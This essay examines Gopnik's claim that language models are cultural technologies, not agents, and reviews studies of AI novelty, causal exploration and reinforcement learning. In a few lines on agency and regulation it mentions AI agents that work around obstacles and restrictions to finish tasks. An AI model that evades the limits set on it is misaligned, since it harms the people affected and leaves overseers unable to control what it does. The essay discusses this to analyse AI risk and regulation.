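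Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, object to the phrase "rogue model", which they think shifts responsibility from a company to its product. They are right that the company is responsible, but it would be responsible even if the product were an agent. A dog is plainly an agent, for example, and its owner is still responsible if it bites someone.

Farrell and Shalizi restated their side in May 2026 in *AI as Social Technology*. They call it a "category error" to think that large models will grow into agents with motives of their own. They say that current AI, like markets and bureaucracies, has nothing one could reasonably call intentionality, and that people have always talked about nations and markets as though they wanted things. The essay is mostly about how AI will affect government and mentions AI agents only in passing, but two of its points bear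 on them.

One argument against calling language models agents is that they are not optimizers. An optimizing procedure adjusts the model's numbers during training, but the finished model need not optimize anything. This distinction is sound, because evolution selected people for leaving descendants and many people don't want any. Yet Farrell and Shalizi take much of their approach from Simon, who argued that people don't optimize either, but settle for what is good enough. Nobody concludes from this that people are not agents.

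Farrell and Shalizi also cite research finding that models tend to become "hot messes" as they reason for longer, in ways that scaling does not readily solve. This counts against agency on James's standard, since a system that loses track of its goal is not holding its end fixed. But the finding is about how well models perform, which could change, whereas the category argument, if right, would hold however much they improved.

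The hardest condition for agency in the *Science* article is that an agent designs new goals. Gopnik's side has the stronger argument here, because someone gives a coding agent its task, and models remain weaker at deciding what is worth doing. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

These systems are agents if goal-directed behaviour is enough, and probably not if an agent must choose its own goals. In either case, the library comparison fits them badly, because a library does not try another method when one fails. Their behaviour seems more important than the source of their goals for judging danger, since a system that works around obstacles to finish someone else's task can do a good deal of harm even if it has no goals of its own.

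### What to worry about

Gopnik does not think AI is safe. In the interview with Eagleman, she said that cheap printing spread the ideas of the Enlightenment in the eighteenth century, but that most of the pamphlets in France were libels, lies and soft-core pornography. She calls "let them eat cake", which Marie Antoinette never said, a meme from that underground press. She expects AI to bring similar trouble with misinformation, along with the conflict over how to pay creators, and she worries that a few companies control it. Eagleman was not worried about monopoly, because printing presses were once rare and people now have printers on their desks. She answered that pretraining still costs an enormous amount of money.

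Farrell and colleagues also worry that a model trained to do well on average may make culture more uniform and serve people in unusual circumstances badly, because it will be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones. Farrell and Shalizi apply this to government offices, where an official can use a strange case to rethink a rule, but an algorithm may apply the old rule with great confidence.

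Gopnik says the golem story pushes these concerns aside. Farrell and Shalizi tell an anecdote that supports her. Soon after Donald Trump's re-election, one of them asked somebody close to DOGE, the project to cut back the federal government, whether firing so many experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it wouldn't matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway.

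Hoes and Gilardi (2025), however, found no evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract the general public from AI's immediate harms. In three survey experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, headlines about catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Headlines are a mild treatment, and the experiments do not show what distracts legislators or investors.

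Gopnik's remedy is regulation. In Los Angeles she pointed out that even someone opening a hot-dog stand has to deal with many regulations. Her favourite example is electricity. In 1900 everyone knew that putting wires into wooden houses could start fires, and many houses did burn down at first. People can now live safely with the wiring because of the electrical code, a thick and boring book of rules that she considers as important an invention as electricity itself. Print acquired editors and libel law in much the same way, and Farrell and colleagues stress that such institutions came only from long and deliberate effort.

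Electricity is an odd example, since the *Science* article says it is not a cultural technology. But the example makes Gopnik's case for regulation stronger, because her case does not depend on what kind of thing a language model is.

Gopnik gave the talk in Los Angeles, in a week when the news was full of reports about the American military using AI to help plan attacks. According to the John Templeton Foundation, several guests said afterwards that she might be underestimating the risks of fast-improving systems that influence life-and-death decisions. Gopnik answered that she did not mean to minimise the stakes. She said that cultural technologies have always transformed societies in both creative and destabilising ways, and that the golem story "is actually a distraction from the real worries".

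This is a reply to anyone who thinks "cultural technology" means "harmless". It is a weaker reply to the guests, who could worry about a machine's part in choosing targets without believing in a golem. It also doesn't address systems that work around restrictions. An electrical code can be a fixed set of rules partly because wiring doesn't work around them. AI agents sometimes do, so regulators would need to keep testing them after writing the rules.

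## Whether pooled human knowledge can yield something new

The soup can be better than anything the villagers had at home, but it contains only what they put in. Similarly, Gopnik thinks language models can combine what people already know, often usefully, but cannot find out anything new.

### Two claims about novelty

Gopnik's contrast between imitation and innovation comes from the study of cultural evolution. In that field, innovation means producing new knowledge or skill through contact with a changing world, but this definition doesn't specify how new the result has to be.

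Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, admit that generalising from existing knowledge can produce some novelty. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They describe imitation as interpolation, which stays within existing knowledge, and innovation as extrapolation, which goes beyond it. But in 2025 Gopnik told Eagleman that language models can't find something that is "not just an extrapolation from what people have already done". She was now using "extrapolation" for the only thing the models can do, although the 2023 paper had used it for what they can't. This may only be loose wording in an interview, but it makes it hard to tell where she thinks the limit is.

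Gopnik makes two claims. The extrapolation claim is that everything a model produces summarizes or extends what people have said. The exploration claim is that models, unlike children, do not investigate the world and change their minds because of what they find. Either could be true without the other. A mathematician can prove a new theorem by reasoning alone, and a toddler who drops spoons from a high chair is exploring even though adults already know what will happen.

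### The ruler and the teapot

The 2023 paper tested the extrapolation claim by asking 42 children aged 3 to 7 and 30 adults to choose a substitute for the usual tool in everyday problems. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler doesn't help with drawing a circle, while a teapot has a round bottom to trace. To measure imitation, the researchers also asked which object goes best with a compass, where the correct answer is the ruler. They gave five language models the same questions as text, six times each, to cover every order of the three options.

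| | Which object goes with the usual tool? (imitation) | Which object would do the job? (innovation) |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would score about 33 per cent on the innovation questions. The much lower score of text-davinci-003 suggests that it kept picking the ruler, as one would expect if a model had learned only which words occur together. GPT-4 scored about 9 points below the children, but the standard errors are 3 to 4 points for each, so the gap could be chance. The experiment was good evidence about the weaker models of 2022 and 2023, but even then it was rather poor evidence about the best one.

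Gopnik's group next used pictures in *KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem and colleagues, 2024), showing children aged 3 to 5, adults and four models an everyday object before and after a change. They asked what had changed, how it had changed, and which of three pictures showed the same change in a new object. OpenAI's o1, the best of the models, did well on colour and size but worse than the children on number and reflection. Where the models were weaker, they often failed to apply the rule even when the researchers told them what it was.

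Later models improved on this test too. *Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports results on 700 of the picture problems. GPT-4o answered all three questions correctly on 35.1 per cent of them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2025, did so on 76.0 per cent. The problems are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

### Machines that light up

The blicket detector, which Gopnik helped to invent, tests exploration more directly. The machine lights up when certain blocks, called blickets, are put on it. Some machines need only one blicket (an "or" rule), and others need two together (an "and" rule). In studies described in the 2023 paper, four-year-olds worked out how the machine operated by playing with it. The researchers then described the children's results to language models, which failed to work out the rule. Some of the models cited the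 group's published articles on blickets as the source of their answers.

The comparison was not quite fair, because the children had chosen their own tests, while the models could only read about tests someone else had chosen. In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and colleagues let models choose their own tests. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), the models reliably found "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. Adults, unlike young children, have the same bias.

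In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) described events with two possible causes to people and four models, and tested how they reasoned about the causes. If either cause could explain the event, learning that one was present should make the other seem less likely. GPT-4o and Claude made this adjustment, and of the four models they came closest to the answers from probability theory.

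Gopnik is also an author of the most informative comparison so far. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, built an online version with four objects and renamed the blickets "nexioms", so that nobody could rely on the earlier literature. Any set of the four objects might be nexioms, and the rule might be "and" or "or", which gives 2⁵ = 32 hypotheses. They measured how much each test told the player by

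information gain = log₂(hypotheses left before the test / hypotheses left after it)

A test that halves the list of possibilities gains one bit of information. "Or" machines are easy to work out, because any object that lights the machine by itself must be a nexiom. "And" machines stay dark when any object is tested alone, so the player has to try combinations and rule out simpler explanations.

GPT-5 found both the right objects and the right rule in 22 of 24 "and" games and in all 24 "or" games. Among adults who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 succeeded with "and" and 48 of 51 with "or". The other five models did worse than the adults on "and" games, and DeepSeek's chat model solved only one. The paper emphasises that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers on "and" rules. But it defines the top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could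 have beaten them. The top performers did need fewer tests than GPT-5 used in the games it solved, averaging 8.5 against 10.4.

The same study contains some of the best evidence for Gopnik's view that exploration matters to people. Planning tests helped adults only if they saw the results of those tests. On "and" machines, 69 per cent of adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who simply watched and 12 per cent of those who proposed tests but then saw the outcomes of tests somebody else had chosen.

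### Remixing and checking

Eagleman suggested that models might find new things without exploring. He had been asking them odd scientific questions and thought some of their hypotheses were creative. He explained this as interpolation, in which a model can fill gaps between the things people know. He agreed with Gopnik that a model could not do what Einstein did when he imagined riding on a photon. She added that Einstein's theory also needed other people to go out and measure eclipses.

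Later in the conversation, Eagleman objected that human authors also remix what they have heard and read. Gopnik replied that nobody would want to read a mere summary of earlier work. This does not really answer the objection, because a remix need not be a summary. Her remarks about children are a better answer. She said that children remix what their parents tell them, but also change it according to whether it makes sense. Models, she said, get their variety mostly from randomness and cannot distinguish a surprising answer that might be right from an irrelevant one.

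On this view, the author and the model may start with the same material but differ in how they choose among the results. This is a more promising way to distinguish them, but it makes the distinction depend on how developers train the model. If something could reliably tell good attempts from bad ones, remixing might produce much that is new.

### Cowen's objection

Cowen made this point in October 2025, saying the *Science* article had ignored reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. He said these models could prove some mathematical theorems and almost every day produced a discovery, often minor, that was not already on the internet.

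Gopnik replied that reasoning models work like all the others. The web contains not only facts but also patterns of reasoning, such as the steps people took to solve mathematical problems. A model can find a general pattern in those steps and reproduce it elsewhere. This fits the attribution studies, which traced answers about slopes to documents that explained the method. But Gopnik also concedes a good deal here, because a person can get a new result by applying a known method to a new problem.

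Cowen answered that the models do more than copy human reasoning, and that they get better at it with scale. Gopnik said she would be impressed if models were "actually designing experiments" that revealed something about the world that nobody around them knew. Cowen said they already did that in biology. Gopnik then compared the models to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication, without addressing the biology example.

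Cowen tried again with economics. He said that if he made up a problem nobody had ever seen, the model would beat most human economists at solving it. Gopnik asked whether it would have a new insight about economics or just use the apparatus economists already had. Cowen granted that the demand curve would still slope downwards, but said the model would get the answer and the humans might not. Gopnik was sceptical but said "we'll see what the outcomes are going to be".

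Her question about apparatus is good, but it sets a high standard. Most economists spend their careers using apparatus that others built, and few people would say that these economists never discover anything.

### Training against an automatic check

Gopnik's description of reasoning models leaves out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check scores the model's attempts. In a common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. Training then makes it more likely to repeat whatever was more common in the successes and less likely to repeat whatever was more common in the failures. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. The 2023 paper placed reinforcement learning systems, which learn from acting, closer to the "truth-seeking" side of its divide than it placed the language models of the time.

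The attempts still come from a model that learned from human text, however, and training cannot reward an approach that the model never tries. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this kind of training adds abilities or only brings out those that pretraining supplied. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each try, then

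chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success on each attempt will probably look incapable if tested once, but it has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better on a single try, but the original models overtook them when given many tries. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion adjustable numbers solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries. Lucky guesses do not explain this, because the researchers read an original model's working on 25 very hard questions it had answered and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. They concluded that training had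 made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

This would fit Gopnik's account, since reinforcement learning would then be a way of getting more out of the same soup. But other researchers disputed the claim the same year. The paper *ProRL* argued that longer training could enable a model to solve problems that the original model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

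This is hard to settle with ordinary models because nobody can say exactly what was in their training text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided the problem by inventing a small language of symbols. They pretrained a model on single steps, such as replacing "ae" with "c" or "bc" with "a". Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing long strings to the right final symbol, often without enough room to write out every step. The model began to take valid shortcuts that were not in its pretraining, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a". Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 17.5 per cent of 80 test problems with 1,024 tries at each, and none in the two hardest groups. Afterwards, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 tries.

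The length of training probably explains part of the disagreement. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 tries. In another experiment, though, much longer training modestly improved reasoning. What the model learned beforehand matters too. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models taught only to reason forwards, or only backwards, stalled on harder problems, while a model that had learned both ways could choose between them.

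So short training mostly selects from what a model can already do, while longer training can sometimes combine known steps into procedures the model had never seen. The symbol experiment is a small but clear counterexample to the idea that a model can only reproduce patterns of reasoning from its training text. The shortcuts can count as new even though they followed from the single steps, since people count proving a theorem as a discovery even though it follows from axioms.

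### How the two claims hold up

In May 2025, Gopnik told Eagleman her intuition was that language models were nearing the limits of what they could do. Mathematics is a difficult case for that view and for the extrapolation claim. If a model proves a theorem that nobody had proved, it could not have found the proof by summarizing human writing. Gopnik could reply, as she did about economics, that the model used tools that people had built. It surely did, but so do human mathematicians. If a new proof only extends what people have already said, then so does nearly all human mathematics, and the extrapolation claim no longer distinguishes models from people.

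A proof does not contradict the exploration claim, because it does not depend on observing anything. In the nexiom games, however, GPT-5 chose which objects to test, saw what happened and usually worked out the rule from the results, which contradicts the claim in its general form. This does not meet the standard Gopnik gave Cowen for what would impress her, because the researchers already knew how the machine worked. It also does not contradict her view, which she gave him when discussing robotics, that there is a giant gap between language models and machines that have to experiment with physical things, as two-year-olds do.

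Other tests from 2026 suggest that models may explore well and still draw the wrong conclusions. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) had AI agents experiment on simulated biological networks, each with a hidden fault. The agents could repair systems they could not explain, and sometimes obtained the evidence they needed without working out the cause. In one game in *CausalGame* (2026), an agent sees only the drones that survive and has to allow for those that don't. None of the agents tested showed reliable causal thinking. These are failures to revise beliefs well, which is half of what Gopnik says children do. But many people fail at this too, including a third of the adults who explored the "and" machines.

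Gopnik set a stricter test in Los Angeles in 2026 than the one she gave Cowen. According to the John Templeton Foundation, the system would have to explore "the actual external world autonomously itself". GPT-5 did not explore autonomously, because people set it the task, and the machine it explored was a computer program rather than a physical object.

Another question is how long a change of mind has to last. A model's adjustable numbers stay fixed while people use it, so what it learns from an experiment lasts only in its working text or in notes that a later session can read, unless a developer trains it on the results. A two-year-old can remember what she learns from an experiment without such help.
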